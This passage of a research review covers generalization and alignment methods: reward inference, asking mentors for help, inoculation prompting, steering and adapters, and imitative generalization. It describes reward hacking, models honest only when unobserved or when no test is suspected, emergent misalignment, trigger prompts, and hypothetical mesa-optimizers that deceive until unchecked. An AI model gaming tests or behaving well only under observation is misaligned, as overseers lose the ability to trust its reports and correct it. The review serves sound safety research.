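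They also built a case much like the one with two features that always agree. Two sensors both identify the terrain correctly in training, and the designer happens to base her reward on one of them. In the test, one sensor identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the method treats them as equally likely. Worst-case planning then sends the robot to a target that both sensors identify as the target.

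The robot also avoided lava in a harder version, in which it had no lava feature and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

This kind of caution has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids everything new, including a giant pot of gold. The "worst case" also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to every feature can change which route looks safest. If staying put counts as zero under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. The prior must include something close to the true reward, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem for each candidate. The method would probably be too slow, too cautious or both if applied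 literally to a system with thousands of features.

More evidence reduces the caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then combines them to infer the true reward. If the written rewards are independent given the true reward, their probabilities multiply. A reward written for one map with lava would then narrow down the weight on lava for every other map, just as one distinguishing example narrows down the intended rule in supervised learning.

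Instructions to language-model agents raise the same problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. On 64 software and research tasks of this type, eight frontier models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with a complete one. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence raised its score by 16 to 34 points over telling it to follow the instruction literally, but scores remained below those with complete instructions. In these tasks, the missing information was always somewhere in the project. The agents often failed to open the record that contained it, or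 fixed the reported case and missed the rule behind it.

### Asking for help

When the environment doesn't contain the answer, the system can ask a person. The distinguishing examples then come from deployment, so nobody has to predict them.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what such a system could guarantee. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is to keep the product of these probabilities high. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of safety at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them.

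The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The second is that, under further assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks can both fall towards zero. One assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Another, local generalization, limits the harm from reusing the mentor's answer to a similar input. Using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the resulting rule, which is to act if the situation is close to ones the mentor has already dealt with and to ask otherwise.

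Much then depends on how distance is measured. Moving the coin to the middle of a level changes only a few pixels, but it changes what the agent should do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with an agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the expert chose the agent's next move. The paper compared five rules for asking when the agent was unsure which move to make. All five did better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked once it had already reached the far wall and rarely when it met the coin.

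A detector of unusual inputs, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal activations, worked better than the five measures of uncertainty, but asking at random moments did about as well as the detector. Random requests at least came early enough to be useful.

To find out why, the researchers trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that saw only the agent's activations asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins were common. The agent's activations apparently did not represent the coin, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no difference to the critic's estimates. The coin was redundant in training, so the agent never needed to represent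 it, and the coin therefore could not affect how uncertain the agent was.

Language models know far more about the world, but they too have often asked too few questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database question, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, and 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, compared with 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for Gemini 3 Flash.

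Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion weights for both recall (the share of gaps it asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that were relevant). The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training in one domain also helped in the other. But the reward required a list of the missing facts, so the designers again had to know the ambiguities during training. A mentor also can't answer questions about things the mentor doesn't know, such as an undetected theft from the vault.

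### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Labels normally depend only on the result of a model's work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models guess an answer to a science problem and then check it instead of deriving it. Under a reward for correct final answers, a model does better by guessing than by giving up, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

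Reward hacking means getting a high score without really doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Wang (2026) found that models can learn it in fine-tuning even if only a small fraction of the examples contain it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) shows that a model can still learn to hack when the developer filters out all such examples.

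Researchers used simple programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. GPT-4o-mini first solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers used another model and manual checks to filter out the hacks, which left 146 honest solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during fine-tuning, hacking went down.

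The reasoning that came before the code probably explains this result. In half of the honest solutions, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In some, the model considered a special case for the wrong test but then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning made all of this text more probable, including the thoughts about special cases, even for prompts that no longer asked for them. The labels were perfect for the final code, but the training loss also covered the reasoning, which nobody had labelled. This suggests that the objective was not fully correct, because it rewarded more than its designer had checked.

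Azarbal and colleagues had not tried training on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of this explanation. They did train other models on the same 146 solutions, and hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore seems real but can be smaller than the ordinary benefit of training on honest code. They think it is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

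Penalizing suspicious reasoning would be risky, as the accidental penalty in Google's training run suggests. A developer could instead select examples whose reasoning is also good, though this assumes that the written reasoning shows why the model acted as it did.

### Examples that look like tests

Distinguishing examples for safety often have to be artificial. To separate "be honest" from "be honest when someone would notice a lie", a developer might build a scenario in which the model seems to be unobserved and reward it for honesty there. If the model takes the scenario at face value, this rules out the second rule. But it leaves a third rule, "be honest when someone would notice a lie or when the situation looks like a test". If every such scenario contains some sign that it is artificial, the third rule agrees with the intended one on all of them, and adding more scenarios with the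 same sign would not separate the two.

Training can even favour the third rule. Suppose that graders of ordinary tasks miss some lies and reward them, while the scenarios penalize every lie. A model that can tell the scenarios from ordinary tasks can then earn more reward by lying only in ordinary tasks than by always being honest. Adding more scenarios would penalize lying in them more, but it wouldn't reduce the reward for lying elsewhere. Training would favour the third rule less if graders caught more lies in ordinary tasks, or if the scenarios resembled real use so closely that the model couldn't reliably tell the difference.

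Training on scenarios similar to a safety test also makes the test less informative, since a good result may show only that the model has learned how to behave in such scenarios. Developers can reserve some kinds of distinguishing situations for testing, but they then have fewer examples for teaching the intended rule. And each time they change the training because of a bad test result, the test becomes a little more like training data.

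## Supplying the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Writing distinguishing examples requires separating good behaviour from bad in the data, but sometimes every available example shows a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In a simple case from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote all the answers to a set of school maths problems in Spanish and capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Afterwards, the model used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. If a developer wanted only the capitals to carry over, a KL penalty or training only the late layers would be of little use, because these methods limit the spread of traits without distinguishing between them.

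Tan and colleagues left the answers unchanged and added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example as a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. They call the method inoculation prompting.

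### Less left to learn

If something temporary already produces the unwanted trait during training, the loss puts less pressure on the model to learn it permanently. If a is the strength of the trait in the model's permanent weights and c is the strength that the temporary addition contributes, on a scale where the training answers have strength 1, then the squared-error loss for this trait is (a + c − 1)². Without the addition, training raises a to 1. With c = 0.9, a stops at 0.1, which is all that remains once the developer removes the addition. The addition doesn't supply the wanted trait, so the model still learns that in full. If c is 1.5, training pushes a down to −0.5, because the addition supplies more of the unwanted trait than the training answers contain.

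If this explanation is right, a prompt works only if it elicits the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about subtle errors in code protected a model trained on insecure code, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching experiment with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect.

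Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and found that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly tend to protect better. In some of their tests, a prompt elicited more of the trait than the training answers showed, so the predicted effect of training was negative, as with c = 1.5. In the discussion of the announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project writes that the team first thought asking for the bad behaviour would keep the model obedient, since it would be following instructions. He now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data.

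The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the same prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacks and unpopular tastes in art and music. In each case the prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts.

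### Vectors and adapters in place of prompts

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the model's internal activations. A researcher collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that show its opposite, and takes the difference between the two averages as a vector v. During fine-tuning, the model adds this vector to its activations h at one layer:

h ← h + ε·v

Here ε sets the strength. The developer removes the vector after training.

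*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with inoculation prompts by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge model gave the unprotected model an "evil" score of 92, compared with 33 after steering and 32 after inoculation prompting. The prompts lowered the loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.36 before training, which fits the explanation above. Steering at the strength used, ε = 2, raised the loss to 3.97. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, but the evil score kept falling at higher strengths, from 63 at ε = 1 to 3 at ε = 9.

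By the chain rule, the slope of the loss as ε changes equals the sum, over all positions in the text, of the loss gradient along v. This sum changes sign where the loss stops falling and starts to rise. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than fits the data, and training pushes the activations away from v. This may be why steering can also remove a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued to train an already malicious model on malicious answers, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while a set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. The explanation is incomplete, because prompts protected equally well after the researchers deleted the part of the gradient that lies along v.

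In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supply the unwanted trait with a small add-on network. They first train a low-rank update, like those used in LoRA, on data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this inoculation adapter, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits. They then deploy the model with only the second adapter.

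Two other versions add gates. In the simpler one, a learned gate between 0 and 1, which depends on the input, scales each component of the frozen adapter. The other version also scales the corresponding component of the second, trainable adapter by 1 minus the gate, so the trainable adapter contributes less where the frozen one contributes more.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite of supplying the trait. It finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning:

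h ← h − Q·Qᵀ·h

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The new weights then can't use these directions to fit the data. But the data still contain the trait, so the model may learn to produce it through other features, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models did.

### Nine setups

Riché and colleagues compared these methods and a KL penalty in nine setups, using models from what they count as five families. Every setup had a wanted and an unwanted trait, and both would normally spread to new inputs.

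| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stating how confident it is | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | citing academic sources | emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | technical terms | emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
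| Qwen3-32B | advertising products | emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | capital letters | sycophancy |

The fifth setup shows how the comparison worked:

1. GPT-4.1 translated 5,000 reckless answers about extreme sports into French. It also wrote a harmless French set, which the researchers used to train a reference model.
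2. Another model rewrote the answers in 5,000 general conversations to make them egregiously misaligned. Riché and colleagues trained the inoculation adapter on these.
3. They froze this adapter, attached it to Qwen2.5-7B and trained a new adapter on the French sports answers for one pass through the data.
4. They removed the inoculation adapter and asked the model 48 general questions, ten times each. A judge model scored the answers much as in earlier work on emergent misalignment.

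The plain adapter and the simpler gated version reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the models used French about as much as they did with prompting. The version with two linked gates performed about as well as prompting.

To average over the setups, the researchers put both traits on a scale from 0 to 1. For the wanted trait, 0 is the original model's level and 1 is the level after training on clean data. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after ordinary training on the mixed data. Both scales matter because a model can do well on one of them by learning neither trait or both.

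No method was best at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most among the three versions, but it kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. The simpler gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The version with two linked gates kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training did and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as steering did.

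Concept ablation did worse than this group on average, and the KL penalty did worst of the four baselines, even though the researchers chose the best of three penalty strengths for each setup. They computed the penalty on neutral prompts, which the original model answers in English, so a French answer raises the penalty just as a misaligned one does. Kaczér and colleagues got better results from a KL penalty, but they did not want any trait to spread.

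The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, and Riché and colleagues say that the size of the adapters' advantage remains uncertain. The choice of setups probably favored the adapters, because three setups use traits that prompts struggle to elicit, which lowers the average for prompting. The choice of settings probably favored prompting and steering. In the four setups with emergent misalignment, their results are the best from three candidate prompts, while the researchers trained only one plain adapter per setup.

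A control experiment supports the proposed mechanism. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as ordinary training. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait suppressed the target trait somewhat, but much less than an adapter that carried the target trait itself. Target-trait adapters trained on general conversations worked about as well as those trained on rewritten answers to the task's own questions, so the adapter's training data did not have to resemble the task.

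### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

A prompt can't supply a trait if the model refuses to show it, can't perform it or doesn't follow instructions reliably. The last three setups in the table test these cases, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods there. Concept ablation did slightly better, steering worked in two of the three, and every adapter version worked in all three.

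In the cipher setup, the first letter of each word moves 7 places along the alphabet, the next moves 8, and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". Llama-3.1-70B could not write in this cipher when instructed to. Ordinary training on 50,000 encoded French answers began to teach it, though the decoded French was still poor. The models trained with inoculation adapters learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in their training answers was encoded. The frozen adapter had already learned the encoding from other text, so the new adapter apparently had mainly the language left to learn.

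This advantage depends on having separate examples of the unwanted trait. A developer who doesn't know about a trait can't describe it in a prompt or collect data for an adapter.

### When the prompt becomes a cue

An inoculation prompt that appears in every training example adds a second feature that always agrees with the first. The model can learn a trait for all contexts, with strength a, or only for contexts that contain the prompt, with strength b. Training now stops when a + b + c = 1, and gradient descent from zero divides the remainder equally:

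a = b = (1 − c)/2

Because c is 0 for the wanted trait, the model shows that trait at only half strength once the prompt is removed. An irrelevant prompt, with c at 0 for both traits, would halve both.

Using many wordings of the prompt should help. With n equally common wordings, every example strengthens the general tendency, but only one in n strengthens the response to any given wording. The general tendency is then a = (1 − c)·n/(n + 1). As n grows, the wanted trait rises from ½ towards 1, but the unwanted trait also rises, from 0.2 towards 0.4 if the prompt elicits it with strength c = 0.6.

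Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found much the same pattern across seven setups. A fixed inoculation prompt reduced both traits in six of them. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey or Venus, suppressed some traits in five, though in the Spanish and capitals setup they made the traits spread further, which the arithmetic above doesn't predict. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt usually brought back the wanted trait and often the unwanted one. Each of their results comes from a single seed. They still think that when inoculation works well, it works mainly by targeting the unwanted trait.

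Grant and colleagues' evidence is more favourable on irrelevant prompts, since neutral prompts left the "evil" score at 95% of its unprotected level. But their protected models also lost much of a harmless trait. When the malicious training answers were all in capitals, the unprotected model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, compared with 55% after inoculation prompting and 51% after steering. They had set each method's strength to keep roughly half of the capitals. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the malice but also most of the capitals.

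A prompt can also suppress the wanted trait by asking for exactly what the training answers contain, because the loss is then already low and the model learns almost nothing. Riché and Warncke suspect that this explains some apparent successes, including those of prompts that directly request harmful medical advice.

### Traits that return under related prompts

If the model has learned the trait partly as a response to the prompt, restoring the prompt should bring the trait back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the original prompt does bring it back, and that other prompts do too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure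 code gave such answers.

In another experiment, they mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when answering in the format of those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but the models gave it nearly every time with the prompt, apart from one that the researchers excluded because inoculation had failed. Models also gave the name under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!" the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the seed. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and models trained with it gave the name only under very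 similar prompts.

Using an invented word in place of ordinary ones doesn't stop other prompts from increasing misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contain an invented word that marks a quarantined environment. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, three new prompts without that word all increased misalignment, although they had no effect before fine-tuning.

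Inoculation adapters avoid much of this. Riché and colleagues tested three setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, such prompts could still elicit the unwanted trait. The plain adapter added no new triggers in these setups, the simpler gated version added a few weak ones, and the version with linked gates added several clear ones, though weaker than those from prompting. An automated search by another model also found no new triggers for the plain adapter or the simpler gated version, but this is modest evidence because the search covered only two setups and 20 conversations per model.

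A likely reason is that a user cannot restore the frozen adapter with a prompt. The new adapter may well learn some behaviour that depends on the frozen one, but the cue for that behaviour is gone once the developer removes the frozen adapter. Prompts that openly ask for the unwanted trait can still elicit it.

### The production result

The best-known success for inoculation prompting comes from reinforcement learning at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid found that a prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production setting, although the models still learned to hack their rewards. Anthropic began using the technique to train its Claude models.

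Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why the method did better there than in their own experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has written itself under the prompt, so the prompt already makes those answers likely. To imitate this, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Another possible reason is that the production models wrote out their reasoning. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment under the restored prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is.

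The 75–90% figure comes from evaluations without the inoculation prompt, so it provides little evidence about how the model behaves under related prompts. When MacDiarmid's team instead rewrote finished episodes to include a prompt that allowed hacking and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

Alex Mallen, who worked on the Wichers paper, points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning needed prompts that described the misbehaviour quite specifically. Writing such a prompt requires knowing how the model will cheat. Prompting during reinforcement learning may also lead the model to explore more of the bad behaviour. A variant called recontextualization avoids this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then training the model on them under a prompt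 that permits it.

### Specifying or redirecting

Only the KL penalty adds a term to the loss. Supplying the trait changes the conditions under which training computes the loss, and so changes what the permanent weights have to produce. The developer still adds information about the intended generalization by naming the unwanted trait or collecting examples of it, much as with the penalty on w2 in the two-feature model.

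Supplying the unwanted trait with a prompt often comes closer to redirecting its generalization than to preventing it. Every training example contains the prompt, so the data fit "show the trait when asked" and "show the trait when the prompt looks anything like this one" equally well. Inductive bias determines which prompts are similar enough to elicit the trait, and even a prompt with the opposite meaning can do so. Supplying the trait with a removable adapter comes closer to specifying that it should not generalize, although how much of the wanted trait survives still depends on the setup.

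Suppressing a trait also doesn't specify what should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests models on greatest-common-divisor problems, where a model must reject a user's false claim and give the right answer. Inoculation rarely produced genuine corrections.

A developer can add some of the missing information after inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger. It restores the prompt and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. These examples distinguish "behave well" from "behave well unless this prompt appears". They cover only the restored prompt, so the paper also tests paraphrases and indirect versions of it.

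## Using human judgement to extrapolate

Most of the methods so far add information about a problem the developer has already noticed. Paul Christiano has proposed using a more general source of information, people's sense of which rules are plausible. Most people who saw the training images of stars and moons would guess that "star" refers to a shape and not to a corner of the picture. If training could draw on such judgements for every rule a model might learn, nobody would have to list the unwanted rules in advance.

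### The better-priors argument

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano starts from the claim that ordinary neural-network training relies on the wrong prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis of his proposal, takes "prior" here to mean roughly the network's inductive bias. Nobody chose that bias to match what people believe, so the network can extrapolate in ways people would not endorse. Christiano sees two dangers in this.

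When people can't check the answers to a question, giving the answers that look best to them may be simpler than giving accurate ones, as with the two reporters in the vault example. Christiano adds that AI systems able to use information people can't check are likely to have a competitive advantage. Systems built to help people could then lose out to systems that use such information to gain influence.

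The other danger is that training produces an agent with a better prior than the network's own. The Solomonoff prior illustrates this in an idealized setting. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, it gives a string of symbols a probability by adding up the weights of all the programs that print it. A program of n bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so shorter programs weigh more. Suppose the programming language is so wordy that everything takes ten times as many bits as in a compact language. A pattern that needs 10,000 bits in the compact language then needs 100,000 to write directly. But a program could also start with a 5,000-bit interpreter for the compact language and continue in that language, for a total of 15,000 bits. This indirect program has far more weight.

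Christiano thinks an intelligent agent could serve as the interpreter. Even an agent that knew nothing about its particular world could reason that some worlds are more likely than others, for example because the true one must allow the agent to exist. If the agent's description is short compared with the bits its reasoning saves, the best predictor will contain the agent. The agent might predict well only to achieve some other goal, and stop predicting well once nobody can check its predictions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a learned model is itself an optimizer.

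Experiments such as those with the coin game support the premise that networks have unintended biases that affect how they extrapolate. The steps about agents are theoretical. The claim that the shortest good predictor contains an agent with goals comes from reasoning about idealized programs, not from observing networks, and gradient descent does not weight programs by their length. One reanalysis, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, concludes that the part about Solomonoff induction matters little and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, doubts about the idealization are not enough to dismiss the concern. Christiano thought it unclear how serious either danger would be in practice.

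### Learning the prior, step by step

Christiano called his remedy "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Let D be the labelled training examples and D′ the new inputs, which may come from a different distribution. If both sets were small, a person could study D and then label D′. If only D′ were large, people could label a random sample of it and train a model on that sample to label the rest. The hard case is when D is too large for anyone to study. The proposal is to condense its lessons into Z, a set of instructions or background facts that people can work from.

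1. People rate how plausible different versions of Z are, without looking at D. A model learns to imitate their ratings. Since few people could put a probability on a long text, they would compare two versions and say which is more plausible.
2. People look at an input x from D together with a version of Z, and judge how likely each label y would be if Z were true. A second model learns to imitate these judgements.
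3. The developers search for the Z with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over the examples in D and the two models estimate both probabilities. As the search reaches new versions of Z, people judge those as well and the developers retrain the models.

4. People use the best Z to label a random sample of D′. A third model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of D′.

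The formula in step 3 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the labels are independent once Z is known, the probability of Z given all the data is proportional to P(Z) multiplied by the likelihood of each label. The search therefore looks for the Z that a person would find most probable after learning from all of D, although no person has to consider more than one example at a time. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim is a distribution of beliefs rather than a single best guess. Z can express some of this itself, for instance by stating that most but not all huskies have a certain feature. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is hard to see how the published descriptions could produce anything except a single most probable Z.

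| What the model imitates | Where it gets its training examples | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how plausible Z is | versions of Z that come up in the search | other versions that come up in the search |
| Judgements of labels in D, given Z | inputs from D, with those versions of Z | other inputs from D, with those versions of Z |
| Labels for D′, given the best Z | a random sample of D′ | the rest of D′ |

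In ordinary training, the network generalizes from D to D′, whereas here a person does so by reading Z and applying it to an unfamiliar input. The models only predict more human judgements of a kind they have already seen, so a held-out test is informative.

This is least secure for the search, which selects versions of Z with high predicted ratings. These will include any that the model overrates, so they are not a random sample. Retraining on the current versions should correct some of these errors, and people can also rate the final Z themselves.

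### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with a training set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. The people labelling the new photographs know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart and have no guidebook. Two instructions fit the training photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "if the lower half of the picture is mostly white, it is a husky".

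Suppose there are 100 photographs of huskies, and a person following either instruction would give the right label a probability of 0.9 for each photograph. The log likelihood is then 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, for both instructions. Suppose also that people give the instruction about wolf-like dogs a log prior of −2 and the one about white pixels a log prior of −10.

| Instruction | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
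|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −2 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Mostly white lower half | −10 | −10.5 | −20.5 |

The difference of 8 makes the first instruction about 3,000 times as probable as the second. People who follow the first instruction will label a husky on grass correctly, and the final model learns from their labels. A network trained directly on the snowy photographs could have learned either rule.

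The human ratings serve the same purpose as the penalty on w2 in the two-feature model, but they apply to statements instead of weights. Recording one feature in millimetres changes what a squared-weight penalty favours, but it doesn't make "classify by location" a more sensible account of what a star is.

Enough data can still outweigh the ratings. If the instruction about white pixels gave the right label a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, it would gain about 0.054 on each photograph and overtake the other instruction after 148 of them. This could happen if some of the dogs were hard to make out but the snow was always clear. A longer Z could then do better than either instruction if it included the facts that huskies look like wolves and that these particular photographs were taken in winter. People who read it would know to ignore the missing snow in summer. The scheme might therefore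 cope with a misleading feature that improves the training score, as the surgical ink did, provided the search finds an explanation of why the feature works.

Barnes points out that the scheme is unnecessary for labelling dogs, because labellers could consult a guide or make their own notes from D. It is meant for problems where the relation between inputs and labels is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

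### Finding a text that people can use

Gradient descent can't improve a text the way it can improve weights, so searching through possible instructions is hard. Barnes suggests that people could propose versions of Z and show how they would modify them, and that a model could learn to imitate this exploration and guide the search.

An automatic search might also return text that has the right effect on a model but means nothing to a person. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studies prompts optimized to have the same effect on a language model as a readable original. Randomly replacing words or word fragments changed the effect of the optimized prompts more than that of the originals, so even the odd, non-English fragments seemed to matter. Penalizing unnatural text didn't bring the effect closer to the original's, and neither did allowing only common English fragments. People would presumably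 rate gibberish very low, but the search relies on a model's estimate of that rating, which may be wrong for text unlike anything people have rated.

The instruction "copy the output of this neural network", a case Barnes raised on AXRP, is readable, easy to find and fits D extremely well. If people accept it, everything still depends on how the network extrapolates. So they have to rate it low enough that an instruction spelling out what the network has learned scores higher. Suppose the network's log likelihood on D is −100 and that of the best other readable instructions is only −400. People would have to consider copying the network e^300 times less plausible than those instructions, and their predictions would then be much worse. The scheme is attractive only if such instructions can come close to the network's accuracy.

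That seems doubtful for many kinds of knowledge. People recognize dog breeds partly through perception that is hard to put into words, and a written account of everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. Diagrams might help with dogs, because human vision is so good. Barnes finds it much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

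Length alone may be less of an obstacle, because to label one photograph a person needs only the part of Z about dogs that look similar. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to giving a person a few hours to consult Wikipedia before answering each question, which would make their answers much better while leaving the judgement human. AI assistants could find the relevant passages, or two AI systems could quote from Z to debate which label it supports, with a person as the judge.

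Barnes got the idea from a weakness in such debates. A debater may know from experience that one way of breaking down physics problems, such as using conservation of energy, tends to work better than another, but its only argument may be that method's record on the training data. Checking that record in every debate would be impractical. With imitative generalization, the developers would go through the data once and store the lesson in Z, where debaters could cite it later.

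### Networks with annotations

Barnes also considers making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", instead of plain text. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, starting from a network already trained on D. People could then leave some of the work to the network. A blind person with only written instructions would have to calculate the edges in a photograph pixel by pixel, but could label it quite easily if told which detectors for ears, tails and fur were active.

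However, the notes may be false. If a circuit that detects snow carries the note "detects huskies", people who trust the note will still label every training photograph correctly. Barnes therefore proposes that people also rate whether the notes fit the network's structure. They would be suspicious if the supposed husky detector took its input from a snow detector and not from the detectors for ears, tails or fur. Other false notes would cause labelling mistakes. For example, someone who believed that a pointed-ear detector detected boats would make mistakes about dogs.

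This answer works best when people know what the structure should look like. In an unfamiliar field, a false note could fit every training label and also look reasonable. Barnes accepts that it is unclear what kind of notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to judge whether it is plausible or to use everything the network has learned.

### Can people judge what is plausible?

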